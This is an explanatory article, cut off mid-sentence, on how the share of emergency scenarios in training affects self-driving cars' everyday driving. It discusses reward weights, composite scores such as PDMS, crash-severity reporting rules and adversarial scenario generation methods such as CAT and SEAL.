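# How training self-driving cars for emergencies affects their everyday driving

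## The question, and how a self-driving car learns

In a self-driving car, a computer does the steering, braking and accelerating. Engineers write some of the rules for this by hand, but much of the car's behaviour now comes from machine learning. They show a computer model many examples of driving, or let it practise in a simulator, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its output improves. Nearly all real miles are everyday driving, meaning ordinary traffic in the proportions in which it occurs, so a representative sample of those miles would contain very few emergencies. Developers therefore often add emergencies on purpose. The training mix is the share of everyday, difficult and emergency situations from which a model learns, and changing it can make the car's everyday driving better or worse.

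In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the philosophers Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who disagree about what mix of data to train a self-driving car on. One would use only typical driving, while the other would split the data evenly between everyday driving and accidents. The two then join the same team and argue about how much of the data should show accidents in which the car can no longer avoid doing harm. One would leave these accidents out because they are rare. The other answers that, even so, it is extremely important for the car to do the right thing in them. The first replies that if the team devotes enough of the data to getting certain behaviour in accidents, the car could become less safe in typical driving, or could even get into accidents more often.

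That reply combines a factual claim with a value judgement. The factual claim is that the training mix changes everyday driving, and an engineer can test it by training two versions of a car that differ only in their mix and comparing how they drive. The value judgement is about which version is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the version with more emergency training prevents one serious injury and adds twenty low-speed bumps in every ten million miles. Two people could accept both figures and still disagree about which version to release. People who agree on values can also need facts before they can choose. At one point Basl and Behrends have both programmers agree that they should save as many lives as possible, but they still cannot choose a mix until they know which one saves more.

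Basl and Behrends claim only that training a car for emergencies could affect its everyday driving. They report no experiment, and they state that they endorse no particular view of how developers should train these cars. They wanted to show that designers cannot settle a car's behaviour in one kind of accident separately from the rest of its driving. This has consequences for the use of trolley cases, thought experiments in which a runaway trolley will kill someone whichever track it takes. For that purpose the effect only has to be plausible, but a designer needs to know whether it occurs in a particular car and how large it is. The training might even improve everyday driving, if practice at braking for cars that cut in also made the car smoother at ordinary merges.

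Behrends and Basl (2022) complained in their chapter *Trolleys and Autonomous Vehicles* that people writing about the ethics of machine learning often give too little attention to the details of the technology. Those details matter here because they determine how a change in the training mix could affect everyday driving.

### Which parts of the car learn

Driving software has three jobs. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a description of the car's surroundings, such as a cyclist ahead and a parked van beyond. Prediction estimates what will happen over the next few seconds, for example, that the cyclist will probably swing out around the van. Planning chooses the car's own path and speed, perhaps staying behind the cyclist until they have passed the van.

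In 2020, Basl and Behrends were confident only that perception relied on machine learning. Planning often followed preset rules then, and some developers still work this way. In a report on the British company Wayve, the journalist Norihiko Shirouzu (2026) describes the traditional approach as a blend of AI, hand-coded software and detailed maps that together determine how the car should respond in different situations. Wayve instead uses an end-to-end model, a single learned system that turns sensor readings into driving decisions. Tesla also uses an end-to-end model and trains it on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*.

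The car's design affects the programmers' argument. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the many numbers that training adjusts. If a car plans by handwritten rules, training on extra crash footage can change what it detects, but not the rule for how hard it then brakes. In an end-to-end car, many of the same parameters produce both the emergency swerve and the gentle correction that keeps the car in its lane, so training aimed at the swerve can also change the correction. The worry about everyday driving has therefore become more pressing as developers have replaced handwritten planning rules with learned models.

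### Learning from recordings

Most learned planners begin with imitation learning, in which engineers record expert drivers and train a model to reproduce their driving. For example, a driver might ease off the accelerator as a light ahead turns yellow. The model receives the video up to that moment and outputs a path for the next few seconds. The training procedure measures the gap between this path and the one the driver took, adjusts the model's parameters slightly to shrink the gap, and moves on to the next recording. A scene that appears ten times in the data leads to ten such adjustments, so the mix of scenes affects what the model learns.

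*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes in detail a planner from the chip company NVIDIA that began this way. The model uses two seconds of past driving to predict the car's path over the next six. NVIDIA's data for training and testing included 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries, and its *LLM Info* gives roughly 115,000 hours for a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super. The NVIDIA researchers still describe imitation-trained models as brittle in rare, safety-critical situations, because the recordings contain so few of them. Good drivers provide excellent examples of everyday driving, but they mostly stay out of trouble.

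One remedy is fine-tuning, which continues the training of an already trained model on a narrower set of data. NVIDIA's researchers fine-tuned their model on 700,000 video segments in which the driver made a clear decision, such as slowing for a vehicle that was cutting in, and paired the segments with short explanations of the decision. They left out clips in which little happened. This makes training more efficient, but most driving is uneventful, so a developer who fine-tunes on eventful clips has to check that the model keeps the skills it learned earlier.

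### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning does not need a recorded answer. The model drives, normally in simulation, and gets a score based on the outcome. The training procedure then makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. NVIDIA's *How to Post-Train Autonomous Vehicle Models in Closed-Loop with NVIDIA Alpamayo* (2026) suggests a deliberately simple score for developers to start from. Progress along the route has a weight of +1, any collision −10, leaving the road −5, and distance from the recorded path −0.01.

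A small example shows what such numbers do. Imagine a simulated car that finds a van blocking part of its lane halfway along its route. Count progress as the fraction of the route covered, and ignore the tiny term for distance. A car that passes the van and finishes scores 1. A car that stops behind the van and stays there scores 0.5. A car that tries to pass and collides scores 0.5 − 10 = −9.5. If the chance of a collision is *q*, an attempt to pass scores on average

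(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−9.5) = 1 − 10.5*q*,

which beats waiting only while *q* is below about one in twenty. Now suppose that the model cannot tell a safe gap from a dangerous one. It will learn to wait behind every van if more than about one in twenty attempts to pass during practice ends in a crash, and the designers who choose the practice scenes largely control that fraction. On real roads, where the fraction is far lower, the same car would sit behind delivery vans for no reason.

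Developers can restrain this kind of drift by keeping the model close to human driving. In the reinforcement-learning stage of *Alpamayo-R1*, part of the score penalises distance from the expert's path, collisions, and jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration). *DriveZero* (2026) starts further from human example. It trained a planner from scratch by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds built from real driving logs, then trained a camera-only model to reproduce the planner's behaviour.

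How well a car learns by trial and error depends on the simulator. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. If engineers replay a recording of the event, the other vehicles move as they did on the day, whatever the car in training does. In a closed-loop simulation, the surrounding traffic reacts when the car brakes, and the car then has to respond to that traffic. Waymo (2026) has also built a simulator that generates scenes its cars have almost never encountered, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way. Engineers can use it to test directly for excessive caution by rerunning a real drive in which the car gave way and checking whether it could safely have driven on.

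Simulations can be closed-loop to different degrees. When NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 in 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each, the camera view changed with the car's movements, but the other vehicles and the pedestrians kept to their recorded paths. If the car brakes suddenly in such a scene, the vehicle behind may hit it because it can't react, whereas a human driver might have stopped. The researchers therefore reported one score that leaves out close encounters from behind. By mid-2026 NVIDIA had released simulated traffic that does react. *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announced the release and acknowledged that most training recipes still used replayed traffic.

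### How developers combine the methods

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a complete system. One large model takes in the sensor readings, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Training signals pass through the whole model, as in an end-to-end design, but it also outputs an explicit list of objects and road features that engineers can inspect. The large model is too slow to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to reproduce its behaviour, which amounts to imitation learning with a model as the expert. Waymo then uses reinforcement learning in simulation, where another model, the Critic, grades the driving.

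The Critic also searches the records of Waymo's fleet for poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments, trains on them, and tests the result in simulation before release. Each update therefore raises again the question of how much of the training data should come from moments that went badly.

A separate onboard program checks each path the learned planner proposes against physical limits and traffic law. It can reject a path that would lead to a collision. It is less obviously useful against the side effects of emergency training, because a needless slowdown on a clear street may break no law and cause no collision. Waymo relies on the Critic, which grades braking comfort among other things, to find such faults.

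*Alpamayo-R1* describes a decision similar to the one in the programmers' argument. For reinforcement learning, the NVIDIA team selected examples where the model's probabilities for its outputs conflicted most with their scores. They then added a similar proportion of randomly chosen examples to keep the data varied and the training stable, which made the mix close to half and half. The selected examples are informative but not necessarily dangerous. Still, the team's reason for adding random examples is a practical concern related to the worry about typical driving.

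### Unavoidable harm and avoidable emergencies

The accidents in the philosophers' argument differ from those in most engineering experiments. An emergency scenario is a rare situation in which a crash is close and the car must act quickly to avoid or soften it. Basl and Behrends discuss a small subset of these. In one of their examples, a group of pedestrians runs into the street, and the car can miss them only by turning and killing a pedestrian on the pavement. This is an unavoidable-harm scenario, in which every available action hurts someone. In most emergencies, at least one available action would hurt no one. For example, if another vehicle cuts in and the car brakes in time, the result is a near miss, an emergency that ends without contact.

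Engineers who generate emergencies in simulation usually try to leave out the ones the car cannot escape. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) drops starting scenes in which the car never really moves and so cannot avoid a collision. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) excludes 141 of 3,730 simulation runs because the collision was unavoidable. Among the remaining runs in which the car took preventive action, about a third ended as near misses and just under half as collisions.

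In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) call a scenario solvable if at least one way of driving would get the car through it safely. In an unsolvable scenario, the car receives a large penalty whatever it does, so the training procedure can't use the score to tell better actions from worse ones. The researchers argue that a model trained on such scenarios becomes excessively cautious instead of learning to avoid accidents.

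The line between the two kinds is hard to draw in practice. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026), which generates simulated crashes to test driving software, counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the two seconds before impact, the car had at least 5 metres of room to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*) + 1.5 metres, where *v* is the car's speed and *a* is a braking rate of 6.5 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h this comes to about 16 metres. The formula allows no time for the car to react, and the researchers say they chose the thresholds themselves rather than taking them from an outside standard.

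Their results also suggest that whether a crash is avoidable depends partly on how the car drives. They tested the simulator's built-in driving software in two set-ups with different rules for the car's speed, and 40 per cent of the crashes counted as avoidable in one and 80 per cent in the other. This fits what one of Basl and Behrends's programmers says, that a team can save lives by training a car to stay out of accidents. An unavoidable collision also need not be a moral dilemma, since a car boxed in by two others, with no room to stop, has no choice between victims.

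Engineering experiments therefore provide evidence on the broad claim that the share of emergencies in training changes everyday driving, but weaker evidence about scenarios where harm is unavoidable. Practice at avoidable emergencies can teach habits that are useful every day, such as leaving a longer gap to the car ahead, while learning which of two people to hit has hardly any use in normal traffic. Any everyday benefit that an experiment finds might therefore not carry over to training on unavoidable harm.

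The harm might not carry over either. Mei and colleagues' argument depends on a score that treats all crashes alike. Basl and Behrends consider a different kind of training, in which the designers mark one action in each scene as the desirable one. A model could learn from those labels, as it could from a score that counted the people hurt, so it might never develop the excessive caution that comes from practicing in scenes where a crash is unavoidable. There might still be other side effects. For example, a car trained to swerve away from a crowd might begin to swerve at bus stops, and experiments that leave out such scenes cannot show how often that would happen.

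## Choosing what to measure before training starts

A team that adds emergency scenes to training will normally test whether the car handles emergencies better. The team also needs a separate score for everyday driving, because a combined score can improve while everyday driving gets worse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team tests a car on simulated scenes, of which 99 per cent are everyday driving and 1 per cent are emergencies. The car fails a scene if it hits something or leaves the road. Before the extra training it fails 1.0 per cent of the everyday scenes and 40 per cent of the emergencies. Afterwards it fails 1.2 per cent and 15 per cent. The overall failure rates are

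before: 0.99 × 1.0% + 0.01 × 40% = 1.39%

after: 0.99 × 1.2% + 0.01 × 15% = 1.338%

In 100,000 scenes, the car now has 250 fewer failures in emergencies and 198 more in everyday traffic. The total has fallen, but the car fails a fifth more often in everyday driving, which makes up nearly all its miles.

The comparison also depends on how many emergencies the team put in the test. If emergencies made up 0.1 per cent of the scenes, the car would fail 1.039 per cent of the time before retraining and 1.214 per cent after. The retrained car would look better only if emergencies made up more than about 0.8 per cent of the test. A test set with enough emergencies to study usually has a far higher share of them than real driving does, so the combined failure rate partly reflects the mix of scenes the team chose. Separate scores for everyday driving and emergencies show both changes whatever the mix.

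The team should choose these scores before training starts. If it chooses from a dozen afterwards, it will find some that went up, a few of them by chance, and will be tempted to treat those as the ones that mattered.

Developers also use scores to guide training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, chose hard scenes for further training partly by how poorly the model scored on PDMS, a composite score explained below. They warn that reinforcement learning on hard cases can make a model overfit to them and lose general driving knowledge. Training tends to raise whatever score guides it, so developers who train this way need at least one measure of everyday driving that they don't use in training.

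### What the usual measures record

The collision rate is the number of collisions per mile or per simulated scene. It doesn't measure how hard each impact was or how many collisions the car narrowly avoided. A car that barely moves can also have a low collision rate, so designers also need to measure how far the car got.

Leaving the road is usually a yes-or-no measure of whether any part of the car left the drivable surface. A car can pass even if it wanders within its lane or across the line into the next one. A team worried that swerving practice will make the car drift needs a separate measure of lane keeping.

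Route failure is the share of drives in which the car does not reach its destination, perhaps because it crashed or got stuck. It doesn't count partial success, and on its own it doesn't penalize an unpleasant ride. Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 simulated routes covering 44 kinds of interaction with other traffic, therefore reports success rate, efficiency and comfort separately, along with an overall driving score (*SparseDriveV2*, 2026).

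Route progress is a finer-grained measure. *NAVSIM* (2024) calculates it by dividing the distance the car covers along its route by the distance a rule-based planner with perfect knowledge of the surroundings could safely have covered. Low values suggest excessive caution, but higher values are not always better. Human drivers averaged 87.5 per cent on NAVSIM's test scenes, so a car that rises from 88 to 93 per cent may simply have become pushier than the human drivers.

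The hard-braking count is the number of times the car slows more sharply than some threshold, for example 3 metres per second squared. Hard braking is often right in an emergency but a fault on a clear street, so a single count for both kinds of scene would be almost meaningless. The count also misses needless slowdowns that stay below the threshold. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, measures abruptness. A car that goes from coasting to braking at 3 metres per second squared has a jerk of 6 metres per second cubed if the change takes half a second, and 1.5 if it takes two seconds. A needless stop has low jerk if it is smooth, so this measure would miss it.

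Time to collision is the time left before two road users would hit each other if both kept the same speed and direction. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has four seconds. The measure catches close calls that a collision count leaves out, but it can miss dangerous tailgating because it depends on closing speed. If a car follows 5 metres behind a lorry and both travel at exactly 100 km/h, the time to collision is infinite, even though the car would have almost no chance of avoiding a crash if the lorry braked.

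Rear-end collisions are the easiest measure to overlook. If emergency training makes a car brake for a drifting plastic bag, the driver behind may hit the car, and under most scoring rules, that driver would be at fault. *NAVSIM* does not count being hit from behind as the car's fault, and acknowledges that its score therefore gives little weight to what is behind the car. But counting every rear-end collision against the car would also be wrong in simulations with replayed traffic, where the vehicle behind cannot brake in response. It is best to count these collisions separately, in a simulator where the traffic reacts, and to record what the car was doing in the seconds before each one.

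### How a composite score can hide a change

Researchers often merge several measures into one number so that they can rank models. A common one is PDMS, the Predictive Driver Model Score, which NAVSIM introduced and which *ReactDrive* (2026) still uses. The car plans a path for the next four seconds, a simulator moves it along that path while the other road users follow their recorded movements, and the scene gets the score

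PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC stands for "no at-fault collisions". *CodeWAM* (2026) defines it as 1 if the car caused no collision, 0.5 if it hit an object such as a bollard, and 0 if it hit another road user. DAC, drivable-area compliance, is 1 if the car stayed on the road surface and 0 otherwise. These two terms multiply everything else, so hitting a road user or leaving the road reduces the score for the whole scene to zero. EP is route progress, from 0 to 1. TTC is 1 if the time to collision stayed above a set limit throughout, and C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stayed within comfort limits.

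The formula is lenient towards caution. A car that stands still for the whole scene makes no progress, but it keeps its distance and disturbs nobody, so it scores (0 + 5 + 2)/12, or 58 per cent. Other formulas are harsher. The closed-loop simulator HUGSIM multiplies the quality of the driving by the share of the route completed, so a car that never sets off scores zero (*Latent-WAM*, 2026, gives the full formula).

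In a hypothetical example of what PDMS can hide, a team retrains two copies of the same model, each with a different training mix. The original model and both retrained versions stay on the road, keep the required distance and drive smoothly except when they collide with another road user.

| Version | Collisions per 100 scenes | Progress in the other scenes | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 90% | 93.92 |
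| Car A | 4 | 95% | 94.00 |
| Car B | 1 | 88% | 94.05 |

For car A the sum is 0.96 × (5 × 0.95 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.94. Car A has twice as many collisions as the original and makes up for them by driving faster. Car B has half as many collisions and drives more slowly. Their scores differ by a twentieth of a point, far less than chance can produce. When the NAVSIM researchers trained one model three times, changing only the random starting point of the training (the seed), it scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4. The weights also reflect a value judgement. In this example, avoiding one collision in 100 scenes is worth a little over two percentage points of progress, and a designer who adopts the score accepts, perhaps without noticing, roughly that trade-off.

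Reporting the average of each term next to the total helps, but it still leaves out some information. *PlanWAM* (2026) notes that PDMS is an average of scores for individual scenes, so putting the average terms into the formula may not give the published total. The averages do not show, for instance, whether the car was slow in the same scenes where it was at risk. A team can check this if it keeps the results for every scene.

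The choice of scenes limits PDMS as a measure of everyday driving. Most recorded driving is so simple that a program that only holds its speed and direction scored 79 per cent on the full dataset, against 91 per cent for human drivers. NAVSIM removed every scene in which that program scored above 80 per cent, which lowered the program's score to 22 per cent. This allows a better comparison between models, but it discards many of the uneventful stretches where needless braking would be easiest to spot.

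They also removed scenes in which the human driver scored below 80 per cent, to exclude faulty labels and scenes without an acceptable solution. Under the scoring formula, a human driver whose time to collision fell below the limit could score at most 58 per cent, so the filter also removes these close calls. The remaining scenes mostly show difficult driving, without the easiest everyday scenes or many of the emergencies.

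The comfort score, which measures smoothness, hardly affects the ranking, because every model in the researchers' main comparison scored at least 99.8 per cent, including a program that held its speed and often crashed. A team that expects emergency training to cause small, unnecessary slowdowns should count them directly.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) extended the score with two more multipliers, for driving in the permitted direction and obeying traffic lights, and added lane keeping to the weighted average, where it counts for 2 parts in 16. The extended score also cancels a penalty if the human driver in the same scene broke the same rule, for example by crossing the centre line to get round an obstacle. Hard braking therefore lowers the score only where the human driver did not also brake hard.

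The same researchers tested how well such short simulations match longer closed-loop ones. Across 83 planners, the correlation was 0.83 for a single four-second plan and 0.89 with a second stage, in which the car had to plan again from positions near the end of its first path. That is good agreement, but the planners ranged from programs that held a constant speed to sophisticated learned models. Planners that different are easier to rank correctly than two versions of one car that differ only in their training mix. A designer can use the short simulations to discard bad versions and should compare the rest in closed-loop simulation.

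### How severe a collision was

In PDMS, a walking-pace nudge against another car and a fatal impact with a pedestrian both score zero. NVIDIA's starting score for reinforcement learning also treats all collisions alike. This is partly because many driving simulators represent road users as moving boxes and register a collision when two boxes overlap, without modeling damage or injuries. But these simulators also track how fast each box is moving, so a team can record the speed and angle of every impact, and who or what the car hit, with almost no extra work. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a rise from 10 collisions to 15 means five more minor scrapes or five more deaths.

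Official statistics grade crashes by severity, and the simplest scheme has three levels. For 2019, *Traffic Safety Facts 2019*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists 33,244 fatal crashes, 1,916,000 with injuries and 4,806,000 with property damage only, all reported by the police. About seven in ten involved only property damage, and about one in 200 was fatal. If a team counts all crashes equally, its total will therefore consist mostly of the least harmful kind.

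Police officers in the United States also grade the people involved on a five-step scale known as KABCO: killed, suspected serious injury, suspected minor injury, possible injury and no apparent injury. According to *Injury Severity Levels from Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes and Harmful Event*, "possible injury" covers limping, nausea, a complaint of pain and a momentary loss of consciousness. Officers judge by what they see or are told at the time, so the grade can differ from what a doctor finds later. Researchers who need medical severity often use statistical tables to convert police grades into MAIS, which grades each person by their worst injury.

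Crash reports for self-driving cars follow a different scheme, based on events that are easy to establish. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, if any vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag deployed, or if a vehicle had to be towed. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if they probably caused more than $1,000 of damage. Below that amount, the company has to report a crash only if its car was the sole vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object.

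These rules leave a gap that matters for emergency training. The order defines a crash broadly, so a car counts as involved if its braking contributed to a collision between others, even if nothing touched it. But if a car brakes for no reason and the driver behind bumps into it, causing $600 of damage and no serious injury, the company need not report the crash. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the previous version of the order covered all crashes of such cars, and that the agency wanted to reduce the burden and focus on safety-critical information. A fall in reported minor crashes after the change took effect in June 2025 may therefore be partly due to the new rule.

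Many minor crashes between human drivers also go unreported. Drivers may settle a small dent privately, and states set damage thresholds for reporting. In NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes*, completed in 2010, people described 2,299 crashes, including 697 that were not reported to the police. After weighting, about 30 per cent of crashes were unreported, compared with 47 per cent in a similar survey in 1981. Most crashes in both surveys caused only property damage, though some of the unreported ones injured people.

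A later estimate also suggests the gap is large. In *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) estimate that crashes damaged 23 million vehicles in 2019, including those in unreported crashes. If each of the roughly 6.8 million police-reported crashes had damaged two vehicles, they would account for fewer than 14 million.

A self-driving fleet with good sensors may record nearly every contact, so its minor accidents will look frequent compared with police figures for human drivers. A more reliable comparison is between two versions of the same car with the same sensors and the same rule for what counts as contact.

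### What to record before training

That comparison requires a baseline, a full record of how the existing car drives before its training changes. NHTSA's crash form, the *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), is a useful model for the part that identifies the car. Its fields include the hardware version, the software version, the mileage and the highest injury severity alleged. For a simulated test, the team should also record the simulator version, the exact list of scenes, whether the other traffic reacts, and every threshold, such as how sharply the car must slow for the braking to count as hard. Changing a threshold between two tests can make the car appear to improve when its driving is the same.

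The results need two columns. With invented figures for 1,000 scenes of each kind, part of a baseline might look like this:

| Measure | Everyday | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions the car caused | 2 | 310 |
| of these, impacts above 20 km/h | 0 | 140 |
| Times struck from behind | 3 | 45 |
| Departures from the lane or road | 4 | 60 |
| Hard braking events | 11 | 820 |
| Average route progress | 97% | 71% |

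Suppose the number of collisions the car causes in emergency scenes falls from 310 to 200 after retraining, but in everyday scenes its hard braking rises from 11 times to 19 and the number of times it is struck from behind rises from 3 to 5. The team can now see a likely side effect and where to look for its cause. Small counts such as 3 and 5 vary by chance, so a real baseline needs many more everyday scenes and results from several training runs that differ only in their seed.

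The team should also write down how much worse it will let each everyday measure get, a limit statisticians call a non-inferiority margin. If it sets these limits after seeing a large improvement in emergencies, it may be tempted to call almost any worsening in everyday driving small.

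## Choosing the emergency scenarios, and how poor ones teach overreaction

After recording its baseline, a team has to choose which emergencies to add to the training. Two scenes that end in the same crash can teach different habits. For example, a van might drift towards the lane line for a second before cutting in, and a car trained on that scene can learn to brake when it sees a vehicle drift. If the van instead darts sideways without warning, the car can only learn to be wary of vans.

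### Where emergency scenes come from

Engineers can train the car on recorded crashes and near misses, hand-built scenes, or adversarial scenarios, in which software controls another simulated road user to cause a crash or near miss.

Recorded crashes show how people behave when things go wrong, but good recordings are scarce. Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RCG*, started with about 1,000 surveillance videos of crashes. They threw out videos with poor pictures, too little footage before the crash, or a collision that nobody could have avoided, which left about 144. The videos came without measurements, so the researchers used software to estimate each vehicle's path. They then labelled 403 actions by 385 road users. Of these actions, 234 reduced the danger, nearly always by braking or swerving, and 117 increased it. In 83 of those 117 cases, the road user failed to react. Most people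 in these videos were trying to avoid the crash or soften it, unlike simulated drivers that aim straight at their target.

The advantage of a recorded near miss is that somebody escaped it, so an escape must have been possible. Engineers can search ordinary driving logs for near misses and other risky moments. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), for example, tests cars on recorded scenes in which the time to collision fell below 0.4 seconds or a vehicle braked harder than 4 metres per second squared. But a recording shows only one escape, from one speed and position. It doesn't show what a car should do if it enters the same scene 10 km/h faster.

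Hand-built scenes give engineers the most control. They can vary the gap or the speed one step at a time, and they know which response is right. Building the scenes takes expertise and a lot of work, and they cover only the kinds of crash the engineers thought of.

Adversarial scenarios take less work to produce. Software can make thousands of them from recordings of ordinary driving and adapt them to the weaknesses of the car in training. Their quality depends on the rule that steers the other vehicle, which researchers call the adversary or attacker. All the experiments in this section use adversarial scenarios.

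### How closed-loop adversarial training works

Zhang, Peng and colleagues introduced closed-loop adversarial training in *CAT* (2023), and later studies use it as a standard of comparison. As Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, describe it, the method takes one recorded scene at a time and repeats four steps:

1. **Predict.** A prediction model takes the first second of the scene and the road map, and generates 32 paths that another vehicle might follow over the next eight seconds.
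2. **Pick.** The software compares these paths with the car's last five drives through the same scene. It picks the path that would have hit the car in the most drives, at the earliest moment. If no path would have hit the car, it picks the one that came closest.
3. **Replay.** The scene starts again. The attacker follows its new path, the rest of the traffic follows the recording, and the car drives itself.
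4. **Retrain.** Reinforcement learning adjusts the car's model according to its score. The car now drives slightly differently, so the software may pick a different path next time.

Attacks are rare at the start of training and become more frequent as the car improves.

Mei and colleagues write the choice in the second step as a product of three probabilities:

P(attacker's path, given the first second) × P(car's path, given the attacker's) × P(collision, given both paths)

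The first factor is meant to keep the attack plausible, but a high chance of collision can outweigh it. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring the middle factor, that the prediction model gives one path a 20 per cent probability and another 2 per cent. The first path has a 5 per cent chance of causing a collision, and the second is certain to cause one. Multiplying the two figures for each path gives 0.01 and 0.02, so the software picks the second path, although drivers would take it a tenth as often.

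The attacker also keeps to its path whatever the car does. Stoler and colleagues complain that such attackers often drive straight at the car without trying to avoid it. In one of their examples, the vehicle that CAT controls stops and turns directly into the car.

### How an unrealistic attack changes ordinary driving

A practice scenario might have a car passing a slow van at 50 km/h when the van turns across its lane and stops 8 metres ahead. Braking at 6.5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 15 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. At 36 km/h it would need less than 8 metres. The car therefore avoids a crash only in the runs where it happened to be going slowly before the van moved, and reinforcement learning makes slow passing more likely. Because the van gives no warning, the car can't tell it from a harmless one, and on a real street it may pass every van at 36 km/h.

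If the van instead drifts visibly for one second before it turns, the car covers almost 14 metres in that second, so it has about 22 metres in which to stop. It can stay at 50 km/h until the drift begins and still have half a second to react. A realistic attack usually comes with some warning, which lets the car learn when to brake as well as how hard.

Unrealistic attacks can teach a car to swerve in a similar way. In NVIDIA's starting score, the penalty for leaving the road is half the penalty for a collision. If an attacker blocks every other way out, the car scores better by driving off the road than by colliding. It may then swerve too readily when a real driver comes close.

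Researchers have seen cars behave like this in recorded scenes without any attacker. In *RCG*, Stoler and colleagues show a car trained on an earlier kind of adversarial scenario overreacting to a merging vehicle and swerving into a third one. In another scene, it takes a double left turn too wide and leaves the road. A car trained on more realistic attacks gets through both scenes. In an example from *SEAL*, a CAT-trained car hesitates while changing lanes, slows down, and is hit from behind. A real driver might have braked in time, but the replayed traffic could not react. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate a difference, so the examples show that overreaction occurs but not how often.

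### What poor attackers did to normal driving

The two studies by Stoler and colleagues used almost the same set-up, so several kinds of attack can be compared. The researchers trained cars in a simulator on 400 scenes from a public Waymo dataset. Each car had a million steps of practice, or about 28 hours of driving, so more practice with attacks meant less ordinary practice. They then tested the cars on 100 other recorded scenes without attackers, and on 100 recorded scenes that they had chosen as hard using a risk score. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination without hitting anything or crossing a road edge or a yellow centre line.

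The methods differ mainly in how they choose the attacker's path:

- GOOSE uses a model that learns by trial and error to bend a recorded path until it causes a collision.
- SEAL also looks for attacks that would make the car brake or swerve, and its attacker can react to the car.
- RCG can be added to CAT or SEAL. From the 32 predicted paths it keeps the six that come closest to the car, then picks the one most similar to known unsafe driving. It learns this similarity from ordinary traffic and from the crash videos.

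The table gives the average success rate over four seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets. The "realism gap" measures how much the attackers' acceleration and braking differed from those of the recorded drivers, so lower is better.

| Attacks in training | Realism gap | Success in normal scenes (%) | Success in hard scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.8 (3.7) | 29.0 (4.9) |
| GOOSE | 0.617 | 43.5 (8.1) | 23.0 (8.2) |
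| CAT | 0.291 | 50.5 (3.6) | 29.5 (10.7) |
| CAT with RCG | 0.281 | 52.2 (6.4) | 33.2 (4.5) |
| SEAL | 0.160 | 54.5 (6.3) | 36.5 (10.2) |
| SEAL with RCG | 0.117 | 55.5 (4.0) | 36.5 (3.3) |

In normal scenes, the cars trained with GOOSE did worse than those trained without attackers, while the cars trained with SEAL and RCG did better. Across the five kinds of attack, the smaller the realism gap, the higher the success. This would be expected if training on unrealistic attacks leads to bad habits, but the methods also differ in other ways, and the pattern rests on only five averages.

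Results also vary widely between seeds. The 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from these averages and deviations for the effect of SEAL with RCG on normal scenes runs from a loss of 1 percentage point to a gain of 12. For GOOSE it runs from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 6. Either result could be due to chance. The gains from adding RCG to an existing method are smaller still, at 1.7 points for CAT and 1.0 for SEAL. The paper's headline improvement of 9.2 per cent is a relative gain over CAT and SEAL, averaged across all its tests, most of which contained attackers.

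CAT shows most clearly why a team needs to measure each kind of failure separately. On average across the seven tests in the RCG study, training with CAT cut collisions from 39.0 to 28.5 per cent of drives but raised road departures from 24.9 to 34.7 per cent. The success rate therefore hardly changed, rising from 36.1 to 36.8 per cent.

Five of those seven tests contained attackers, so these figures don't describe everyday driving. *SEAL* reports the normal scenes separately, as medians over four seeds. In those scenes, CAT cut collisions from 21 to 15 per cent but raised road departures from 28 to 36 per cent. The departures varied a lot between seeds, with an interquartile range of 10 points. SEAL's own attacks also cut collisions to 15 per cent, but left departures almost unchanged at 27 per cent. If that difference is real, training can reduce collisions without making the car leave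 the road more often.

Even the "normal" scenes are harder than average traffic, because the researchers took them from recordings in which Waymo had marked road users as interacting. The cars also drove poorly, with the best of them failing in over 40 per cent of scenes that human drivers had got through safely.

### Studies in which normal driving improved

Three other studies report that adversarial training made cars drive better in normal scenes. They use the same simulator and Waymo dataset, and each includes the necessary baseline, a car trained only on recorded traffic with no attackers.

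Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, present a method called SAGE. They train two versions of a path generator, one that favours dangerous paths and one that favours realistic ones, and blend their parameters:

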